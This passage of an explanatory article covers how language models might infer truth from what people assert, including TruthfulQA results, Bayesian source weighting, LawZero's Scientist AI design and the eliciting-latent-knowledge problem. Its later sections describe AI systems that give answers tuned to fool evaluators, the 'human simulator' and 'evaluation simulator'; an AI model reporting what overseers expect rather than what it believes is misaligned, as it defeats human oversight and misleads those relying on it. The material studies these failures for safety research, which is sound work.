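# Separating what people assert from what is true in AI world models trained on human text

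## Learning about the world from what people say

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Along with grammar and style, a model learns a great deal about the world from this text, including which drugs treat which diseases, how far away the Moon is, and who discovered Neptune. Researchers often use the term "world model" for an internal picture of how things are and what causes what, which a system can use to answer questions that no single text answers.

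All of this knowledge is second-hand. A text records what its author chose to say, and authors make mistakes, repeat rumours and sell products. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the nonprofit LawZero, uses the example of Ptolemy. It is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim itself is false. The text establishes only that he wrote it, but a person who asks an AI system about the solar system wants to know about the Sun. Inferring what is true from what people have said is an open problem in AI safety, and researchers disagree about how hard it is.

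### Predicting the next word

Language models are first trained to predict the next word of a passage. The model receives the opening and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every "token", which can be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word the author wrote. The score depends only on the match with the author's text, so the best-scoring continuation reproduces the author's mistakes and any flattery of a customer.

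To do this well, a model has to work out what sort of author wrote the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and listed ten statements that author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

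When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the type that believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for the first type, which made it produce that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned three ways of describing the toy world but no single overall account of what was true in it, and nothing in its training marked any of the three as correct.

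Real authors do more than list their beliefs. In an account Andreas borrows from philosophy, a person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate based on both, and then writes something. The model is trained only on the writing, so it has to infer the beliefs and desires from the text, and it can evidently infer some of them. Andreas describes a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its internal units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy.

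Another of Andreas's examples is harder to classify. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall together. If Pat had never seen the demonstration, it had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The model was keeping track of both Pat's mistaken belief and the physics. That is more than parroting, although a textbook author would have written much the same thing.

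### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of copying human error. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons why a model might say something false. The first is that the model has not learned a skill well enough. For example, GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), and more training on the same kind of data should help. The second is that people often write the false statement, so a model that fits human text better becomes more likely to repeat it. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Lin and colleagues called answers of the second kind "imitative falsehoods", meaning false statements that the training objective rewards.

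The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. One human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, was truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

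Some of that poor performance came from the way Lin and colleagues built the test. To produce 437 of the questions, they tried candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They therefore checked whether the wording was causing the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these, as they do on most tests. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results suggest that the misconceptions themselves were the main cause of the errors.

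These results come from models now several generations old. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, January 2025) reported that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger models also no longer tended to do worse, even among "base" models, which are trained only on next-word prediction. Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability. Evans, Chua and Lin attributed much of that gap to post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's answers, often using people's ratings of them.

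TruthfulQA is still the standard test of its kind, but a high score on it has become hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. This led to the 2025 version, which offers one right and one wrong answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could still pick out the correct answers 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, using only six surface features such as an answer's length and its number of negative words. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the correct answers and in none of the incorrect ones. Namjoo and colleagues have released a trimmed set of 476 question pairs on which the same method barely beats chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that the test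 has also leaked into training data.

TruthfulQA tests well-known misconceptions whose corrections are widely available online, so a model can score well by imitating the people who write the corrections. That imitation does not help when experts disagree about a claim, or when most of the text about it comes from people trying to sell something.

### What a single report is worth

If reports conflict on whether a drug, compound C, lowers blood pressure, readers can't observe the answer directly and have to infer it from the reports. Statisticians call a quantity that has to be inferred from its observable effects a latent variable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained a latent variable for them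 until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846.

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It starts from a prior, the probability that C works before any report comes in, and ends with a posterior, the probability once the report has been taken into account. To get from one to the other, you need to know how likely the source was to say this if C works, and how likely it was to say it if C does not. The rule is:

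P(C works, given the report) = P(report, if C works) × P(C works) ÷ P(report)

The bottom term, P(report), is the overall chance of hearing that report, whether or not C works.

Suppose the prior probability that C works is 0.3, and a university laboratory says "it works" with probability 0.9 if C works and 0.1 if it does not. All the figures for compound C are invented to show the method. The probability that C works and the laboratory says so is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The probability that C does not work but the laboratory says it does is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The posterior probability that C works, given the laboratory's statement, is therefore 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

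Now suppose the report comes from the manufacturer, which says "it works" with probability 0.99 if C works and 0.95 if it does not. The same calculation gives 0.297 ÷ 0.962, or about 0.31, so the report raises the probability by about one percentage point.

The strength of a report as evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. This ratio is 9 for the laboratory's report that C works and about 1.04 for the manufacturer's. A source that would say the same thing whatever the facts has a ratio of 1, so its reports should not change anyone's beliefs. The table also includes the opposite reports, assuming each source says either that C works or that it does not.

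| Report | Probability if C works | Probability if C does not work | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: "it works" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Laboratory: "it does not work" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Manufacturer: "it works" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Manufacturer: "it does not work" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

What a biased source says can still be informative. The manufacturer's praise is nearly worthless as evidence, but if the same company admitted that C does not work, the probability that it works would fall from 0.3 to 0.08.

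The example also shows how predicting text differs from estimating truth. Before the manufacturer has said anything, the probability that it will say "it works" is 0.962, and a next-word predictor completing its press release should give those words about that probability. Once the manufacturer has made the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.31. A reader who treats the completed press release as the model's estimate of whether the drug works will be badly misled.

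The example assumes we already know how reliable each source is. A model learning from text would have to estimate that too, from the same reports whose truth is in doubt.

### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded will be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will sincerely tell people false things.

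Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who misleads the public by passing on something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false. Similarly, if compound C's manufacturer keeps its failed trials from its press office, the press office can mislead the public about C while being entirely honest. Evans and colleagues worry that something similar could happen by design. If developers reward an AI system for stating a convenient falsehood and also check it for honesty, the easiest way for it to pass is to believe the falsehood.

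For that reason, and because there is no agreed way to establish what an AI system believes, Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. An assessor can then compare a statement with the world without having to know what the system believes. This works for the claim about knuckles and arthritis, but much less well for compound C, where the assessor does not know the answer either. Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors. They propose penalising "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its day should have recognised as too likely to be false.

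Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, uses "honest" in a sense suited to a system whose answers are probabilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an honest answer is calibrated and non-strategic, meaning that it depends on the evidence and the prior but not on the effects the answer might have. An honest answer can still be mistaken. If the laboratory made an error and C is useless, a system that answered 0.79 based on the laboratory's report was still honest in this sense.

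### Four views of the problem

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would learn from each text as an event, "this author claimed x", and infer whether x is true as one of the hidden causes of that event. They expect the truth to be useful in explaining the texts because a single fact can explain many reports, but they describe this as an assumption that needs testing.

A more pessimistic view comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI system to report what it believes even on matters its trainers cannot check. A system that answers as a human judge would can score as well in training as one that gives its own best estimate. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

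Others think ordinary language models may already contain much of what is needed to separate what is true from what people assert. Keeping track of the facts is a good way to predict many speakers who disagree about them, so next-word prediction could produce an internal record of what is true even in a model that often repeats falsehoods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments that found patterns related to truth in models' internal activity without using any labels for what was true. The remaining task would then be to extract that record.

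The fourth view starts from a claim in the philosophy of language that you cannot tell what a speaker believes without assuming something about what their words mean, and vice versa. If that also holds for AI systems, an internal variable can be labelled "C works" only as part of an interpretation of the whole system.

The disagreements concern a few questions. When do conflicting reports contain enough information to recover the truth, and what happens if the sources share a mistake? If a model does settle on a "fact" about compound C, is it the truth or only what well-informed people would agree to say? Does marking text as someone's speech stop a model from learning the flattery and deceit in it? When a person asks in plain English whether C lowers blood pressure, what determines which question the model answers?

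## The case for inferring facts as causes of what people say

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called the Scientist AI. They want it to predict accurately, and they worry that an AI trained to imitate people will also pick up people's goals. For both reasons, they start with the training data. They would record a press release about compound C as something the manufacturer said, and have the model infer whether C works.

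### Two kinds of record

The design uses statements that are either true or false, whether in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is such a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference. Adding context turns both into statements the design can use, since it is either true or false that Yoshua said "Hello!" and that he prefers red to other colors.

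Contextualization means rewriting the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, with details of the source, venue and time. It may also note that the speaker was making a claim about the world. The model only has to accept that the speaker made the statement, not that the statement is true.

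Bengio and colleagues reserve a distinct wording, the factual syntax, for observations and hypotheses about the world. "Compound C lowers blood pressure" can therefore appear in factual syntax as a hypothesis to which the model must assign a probability, even if no record states it as a fact.

Anything that is not a measurement, a computation or a proof is treated as a communication act by default. Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* put both tweets and the claims in scientific papers in this category. The July 2026 paper treats scientific theories the same way, so that the model can weigh a theory against the evidence without having to accept the current consensus.

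The paper's example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The contextualized record is that the society's list stated this in 2025. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis, and the model should give it a negligible probability because it does not fit most of the other data. The details about the source also allow the model to learn how reliable each source is and to weight that source's other claims accordingly.

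The rewriting also keeps the data from contradicting itself. Bayes' rule updates a prior on things that happened, so everything in the data must be able to be true at once. If one web page said that C works, another said that it does not, and both claims went in as facts, the data would have probability zero and the rule would require dividing by zero. If the data instead records what each page said, there is no contradiction, because both pages did say those things.

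This makes it important to keep false statements out of the factual category. The model treats its observations as certain, so a statement admitted as a fact has a posterior probability of 1, and no contrary evidence can lower it. The definition of a factual observation is strict, but the examples are looser. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but neither is a single measurement, a computation or a proof. The link between smoking and cancer rests on many studies, and somebody building the dataset would have to judge that those studies had settled the matter. If they made the same judgement too early about a false claim about compound C, later evidence could not correct the model.

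Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce occasional errors of this sort. They recommend checking data quality and, where safety is at stake, having the model give less certain answers or refuse to answer.

### Making the model take a view on every claim

A model trained on contextualized data could become very good at predicting which companies praise which drugs without ever estimating whether the drugs work, so it might have no useful estimate of whether compound C works. Most text outside mathematics and the formal sciences would also consist of communication acts. The training data would therefore contain few examples of factual syntax on most subjects, and the model might answer badly when someone asked a question in that syntax.

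In response, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record says author A claimed x, the model include "x is true" among the latent variables it uses to explain the record. The model must therefore consider the possibility that A said x because x is true, though it can also use other explanations, such as that A was selling something or had misread a table.

To see how this produces a training signal, write the probability of the record in terms of the claim:

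P(A wrote x) = P(A wrote x, if x is true) × P(x is true) + P(A wrote x, if x is false) × P(x is false)

The data include the fact that A wrote x, but the model has to estimate all the quantities on the right. If its estimates make the record unlikely, training can adjust them, including the estimate that x is true. This can happen even if nobody knows whether x is true. A model that only learned to predict the records, with no latent variables, would get no such signal about x.

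The compound C figures illustrate the size of the signal, assuming a simple scoring method that rewards the model for giving a high probability to each record. The prior probability that C works is 0.3, and the university laboratory says "it works" with probability 0.9 if C works and 0.1 if it does not. The model therefore gives the laboratory's report a probability of 0.34. If the model raises its estimate that C works from 0.30 to 0.31, the probability of the report rises to 0.348, an improvement of about 2.4%. The manufacturer says "it works" with probability 0.99 if C works and 0.95 if it does not, so the same change raises the probability of its report from 0.962 to 0.9624, or about 0.04%. Training on the laboratory's report therefore pushes the model towards believing that C works more than fifty times as strongly as training on the manufacturer's report.

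If that push were the only influence on the model, its probability that C works would rise to 1 after a single favourable report. The probability should stop at the posterior, which is 0.79 for the laboratory's report, so the training objective must also account for the prior.

The signal also depends on the model having an accurate estimate of the laboratory's reliability. If the model had the reliabilities backwards, with the laboratory saying "it works" with probability 0.1 when a drug works and 0.9 when it does not, the same report would lower its estimate from 0.3 to about 0.05. The rule makes the model estimate whether compound C works, but it doesn't provide a way to check that estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect some correction to come from factual observations, including data from medical studies and replicated measurements. For compound C, those might be blood pressure readings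 from people who took it, or from people who took other drugs that the laboratory had reported on.

### From a web page to an answer

The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements, and the Explainer proposes which latent statements to consider. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same division but call the components the "estimator" and the "generator".

Suppose the manufacturer's press release appeared on the company's website on 3 March 2025. A contextualizing program would turn it into a record that the company's press release of that date claimed that compound C lowers blood pressure. During training, the Explainer receives this record and lists statements that might explain it. Under the rule, it must list "compound C lowers blood pressure". It might add "the manufacturer profits from sales of C" and "a trial of C found an effect", and it can also suggest how these statements depend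 on one another. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts the Predictor according to how well those probabilities explain the record.

After training, someone asks in factual syntax whether compound C lowers blood pressure. If the data contains the press release and the laboratory's favourable report, and the two sources err independently, the posterior probability that it does is 0.80. The Predictor can estimate this probability in a single pass through the neural network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

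The slower way, which they compare with Kahneman's System 2, also uses the Explainer. Suppose it proposes the statement "the laboratory's trial was blinded", meaning that the patients did not know whether they were taking C. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.9. It then estimates that C works with probability 0.85 if the trial was blinded and 0.35 if it was not. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35, which is 0.80 again. A realistic case would have far too many combinations of latent statements to go through, so the system would sample some and average the results.

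If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, this average would be the same whatever the Explainer proposed. But a neural network's probabilities are not, and some questions are easier to answer in pieces. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a network's direct estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture is true might be very uncertain, but its estimate could be much more confident after it checks the steps of a sketched proof. When the direct and proof-based answers disagree, training can reduce the inconsistency.

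The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy for this to work. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the prover in a type of system from theoretical computer science, where a more limited but trusted verifier checks the arguments of a powerful, untrusted prover. The Explainer might propose a misleading or self-serving argument, but the Predictor assigns each step its probability. The method therefore relies entirely on the Predictor being neutral and reasonably accurate. If the Predictor treats unblinded trials as being as good as blinded ones, it will not help for the Explainer to point out that a trial was unblinded.

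The wording of a question determines which kind of answer the Predictor gives. When the question is in factual syntax, the Predictor estimates whether C works. A user could also ask what the manufacturer would say about C, and Bengio expects the Predictor to answer that as an ordinary language model would. In the earlier calculation, the answer to the first question was 0.31 and the answer to the second was 0.96.

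Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization loses nothing that an ordinary model learns. To predict the next word of a text, the system could estimate the probability of the statement "this text continues with the word 'lowers'", and do the same for every other word. These are the next-word probabilities. This works in principle, but they have not tested whether a trained Predictor would do it well.

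In the last stage, a separate program from the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides whether to release the number. It withholds the number if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm by too much.

### The posterior as the target

The Predictor is supposed to approximate a particular posterior, which Bengio and colleagues write as

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>)

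Here y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, D<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of n contextualized records, and P<sub>0</sub> is the prior.

The prior covers causal models of the world, which in this framework are computer programs that specify how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. In one program, a laboratory's report on a drug might depend on whether the drug works, the number of patients in the trial, and luck, while in another it might depend only on who paid for the trial. The prior assigns higher probability to programs with shorter descriptions, and updating shifts probability toward programs that make the actual records likely.

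The framework also has variables for which statements ended up in the dataset. This matters in medicine, where a company may publish its successful trials but not its failed ones. A model that accounted for how records enter the dataset could treat the absence of unfavourable reports as a sign of selective publication, and not only as evidence in favour of C.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum of zero only when all the Predictor's answers match the posterior. The objective does not depend on user approval. They do not specify which objective to use, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a problem of this size. How closely the Predictor approximates it would depend on the available computing power and how well the training method works.

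They also don't intend to start from an existing language model, because the guarantees they want depend on the Predictor having trained only on contextualized data, and an existing model has already learned to imitate ordinary text. They do suggest fine-tuning one on contextualized data as an experiment, to see whether it reasons more accurately or behaves more safely.

### Why facts should explain the reports

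The rule includes "compound C lowers blood pressure" among the latent variables, but nothing so far prevents the model from giving it almost no effect on what anyone writes. Bengio and colleagues assume this won't happen, an assumption they call "factual latent dominance". They expect that, with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will give a central role to properties of the world other than people's statements.

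The argument begins with the premise that people usually believe things because of how the world is, and say things because of what they believe. For example, a laboratory reports a fall in blood pressure because its patients' blood pressure fell. A causal model that includes the patients' blood pressure should therefore predict the report better than one that treats the report as having no further cause.

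They also argue that a single fact, such as "compound C has property P", can explain reports in many different places. Suppose five laboratories, each as reliable as the one above, all report that C works. A model that assumes their reports depend on whether C works gives this outcome a probability of 0.3 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.7 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.18. A model that treats the reports as unrelated, each with its overall probability of 0.34, gives it 0.34<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.0045. The five reports therefore favour the model with the shared cause by a factor of about 39. With ten laboratories the factor is about 5,000.

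Finally, facts constrain one another in a way that assertions do not. If C lowers blood pressure, patients who take it should have lower readings than similar patients who do not, and a larger dose would probably have a larger effect, up to a point. If the model revises its estimate of whether C works, its predictions about readings and doses should change too. But when two authors contradict each other about C, both records of what they said can still be accurate.

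The argument gives a good reason to expect the winning models to include shared causes, but it is less clear that the shared cause will be the truth of the claim. In the calculation, a model in which all five laboratories got the same belief from an influential textbook would do just as well, provided that belief had the same statistical relationship to their reports as the truth would. Bengio and colleagues reply that a latent variable with the wrong meaning would fit badly with the measurements, paraphrases and other evidence connected to the statement, and that the model would need a longer description to accommodate it.

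Another gap in the assumption is that it counts as factual any property of the world that is not a communication act. The argument for it includes people's mental states as an example, so a company's desire to sell its drug would also count as a fact. If most of the text about compound C came from its manufacturer, the best explanation of that text could consist mainly of facts about the company. The assumption would then hold even though the model had learned very little about C's effect on blood pressure. The model could at least reflect this uncertainty by giving that effect a probability close to the prior.

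One check that Bengio and colleagues suggest is to look at the explanations that a trained Explainer actually produces.

### How the idea developed

The Scientist AI predates the rule about latent facts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a February 2025 paper by Bengio and twelve co-authors, was mainly about the danger of AI systems that pursue goals. It proposed the Scientist AI as a non-agentic alternative, made up of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded LawZero that June to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

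In the 2025 talk, Bengio called rewriting the data "truthification", because it turns statements that may be false into true ones. He presented it partly as a response to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In a conventional probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from examples that the trainers supply, and they can't supply examples of something nobody has observed. Bengio proposed naming every variable with a sentence. A model that has learned how sentences work might then understand a question about an unobserved cause, much as a person can understand a sentence they have never heard.

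Bengio mentioned using "X is true" as a latent cause only when an audience member asked how the system could infer what was true when so much of its data came from the internet. He agreed that there would not be much training data in factual syntax, but said the model could use "X is true" as a possible reason somebody wrote X, which would force it to judge the truth of X at every step. When another questioner asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that the meaning of a latent variable would drift from the words used to name it. He had arguments that this should not happen but could not rule it out.

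In 2026 LawZero replaced the term "truthification" with "contextualization". Fornasiere and colleagues explained the idea for a general audience, and the July paper made the talk's suggestion a formal requirement on the Explainer.

### What LawZero has proved, assumed and built

The theorems in the July paper cover a small part of the case for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the parts they can't yet formalise. The table sorts the main steps.

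| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Every training record is a factual observation or a communication act | Required; no algorithm given |
| "x is true" is among the latents that explain "A wrote x" | Required |
| Only the posterior achieves a perfect training score | Required; choice of score left open |
| The prior includes a correct causal model of the world | Required; supported informally |
| More data keeps revealing more about the world's causal structure | Required |
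| Factual latents play a central part in the best explanations | Assumed |
| The Predictor allows for the intended meaning of a question | Assumed |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Confident answers that the posterior does not support become rare | Proved, if training brings the Predictor close to the posterior |

A separate theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, provided such Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common.

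The largest missing piece is the contextualizing program. The paper describes what the program's output should look like, but producing that output from real web pages would be difficult. A newspaper might report that the manufacturer of compound C says a university found that the drug works. The program would have to keep track of what each of those three sources claimed. Many web pages have no named author, and others contain text copied from somewhere else. Bengio pointed out that the builders would also need to verify that text attributed to a page came from that page. The July paper leaves attacks on the contextualizing program itself to future work.

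LawZero acknowledges that much remains to be done. When it announced the paper on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it described the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said the team was proposing experiments to test them. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

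In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiments on contextualization or the use of factual latents. The only experimental paper on the page tested whether language models can tell when someone has interfered with their internal activity. The researchers blanked out part of that activity or added random noise to it while the model processed a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is somewhat relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but not to whether it can work out what is true from what people say.

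Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions judged too likely to cause harm.

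## The case that training may produce a simulator of human judgement

A system that monitors other AI systems is most useful on questions its developers can't answer, but they can't check its answers to those questions. Researchers still discuss this problem in the form that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers call the problem by the report's title, usually shortened to ELK.

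### The vault and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does it. A neural network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

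This search favours any plan that ends with a diamond on the screen. Some of those plans stop the thief, but others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the raters may not be able to tell the difference. The owner could install more cameras, but would then have to anticipate every trick the search might find.

Once a thief has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor still gets the footage right, it must be representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They therefore suggest adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, which can use those calculations to answer questions in plain English, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

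The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weaker AI system runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is blatant. People label these cases with the right answers and train the reporter to give those answers. They hope it will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

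To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from one variable to another that depends on it. The two nets may describe the same world differently. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, giving what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

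A direct reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To answer a question about the diamond, it finds the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's variables and calculates what a person would conclude from only the video and the list of actions.

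Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because the people who labelled the cases could see what had happened. They differ only when a plan fools people. If the thief has left a convincing fake, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. An owner who relied on the human simulator would be no better off than with the camera alone. If people mislabel a training case, the human simulator gets the higher score because it reproduces their mistake.

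Suppose developers train a model on questions about drugs whose effects are well established, and then ask it whether compound C works. If the only evidence is the manufacturer's press release, the posterior probability that C works is 0.31, so a direct reporter's best guess is that it does not. Developers who took the press release at face value would think that it does, and a human simulator would agree with them. The developers could not tell from the model's answers about the established drugs which kind of reporter it was.

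### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. The situation does not have to be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. A method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones before anyone has time to replace it. The breaker's situation counts only if the question has a plain right answer and the predictor's own calculations reflect it.

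The builder could first improve the labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A colleague watching the video checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated the colleague would give the same wrong answer and be penalised in training. But a reporter that simulated a tireless person who checks all hundred weaknesses would do as well in training as the direct reporter. It would still miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors no human understands.

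AI assistants could teach the operator more science, which would widen the range of attacks that people can label. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would cover every attack, because training a large network on data may uncover useful patterns more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people. The most accurate model of the vault might not even have a variable for a familiar object such as a diamond. They call this an ontology mismatch, and much of their work on ELK concerns how to translate correctly between the model's concepts and people's when it happens.

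The builder might also penalise complicated reporters, which could make training favour the direct reporter. A human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while a direct reporter needs only rules for translating the predictor's variables into human ones. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The size of a human simulator depends only on how complicated people's reasoning is, but the translation rules grow with the predictor. If the predictor models a room as atoms, the rule for counting the people in it could be longer than a model of the person looking in. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although the breaker's case is less convincing there because a direct reporter can reuse the predictor's work.

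People could also compare answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, except that the tampering leaves a visible trace in only one. A human simulator would report tampering in that one and deny it in the other, which ought to make people suspicious. The counterexample is a more elaborate simulator that gives whatever answers will pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". Keeping false answers consistent across a huge number of cases might take much more computation than answering honestly, in which case a penalty on computing time would favour honesty.

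The counterexamples show that these methods offer no guarantee. They don't establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, or prove that ELK has no solution. In 2021 Christiano estimated the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the team hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. According to *structural proxies*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ARC now works mostly on ways to predict a neural network's behavior more efficiently than by running it on many samples.

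### From a thought experiment to theorems

Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable. One represents an agent's decision, and the other represents the agent's utility, which it tries to maximize.

In the main example, an AI system judges whether code is correct. The code's correctness is an ordinary variable, and the system's answer is a decision. An evaluator forms a best guess about the code, and the system's utility is 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. During training, a human engineer can tell whether the code works. Later, the system is given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer's best guess may then be wrong.

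Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the world is and another for how the system believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's own diagram and observations. For instance, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake about offside. A referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes also makes an honest mistake.

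This definition requires a single best guess, whereas Bengio's requires a calibrated probability. A system with a posterior of 0.79 that compound C works is honest under this definition if it answers that C works. Friedl and colleagues note that the definition would need to change for a system that reports probabilities.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if a system is capable enough, and what it observes is enough to settle the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. In that case, developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. But they might also be rewarding an evaluation simulator, which the paper defines as a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator could also be a machine.

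### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the system's best prediction of the evaluator's answer can differ from its best guess about the truth. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under all the training conditions. By the theorem, every robustly capable agent trained with such an evaluator is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

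Suppose developers grade a system's answers about 100 drugs, and the system has accurate information about all of them. The developers are right about 90 drugs and wrong about the other 10, because they believed the manufacturers' press releases. If the system has learned that press releases mislead the developers, it can score 100 by matching their views, including 10 answers that its own information contradicts. A system that reports its information accurately scores only 90.

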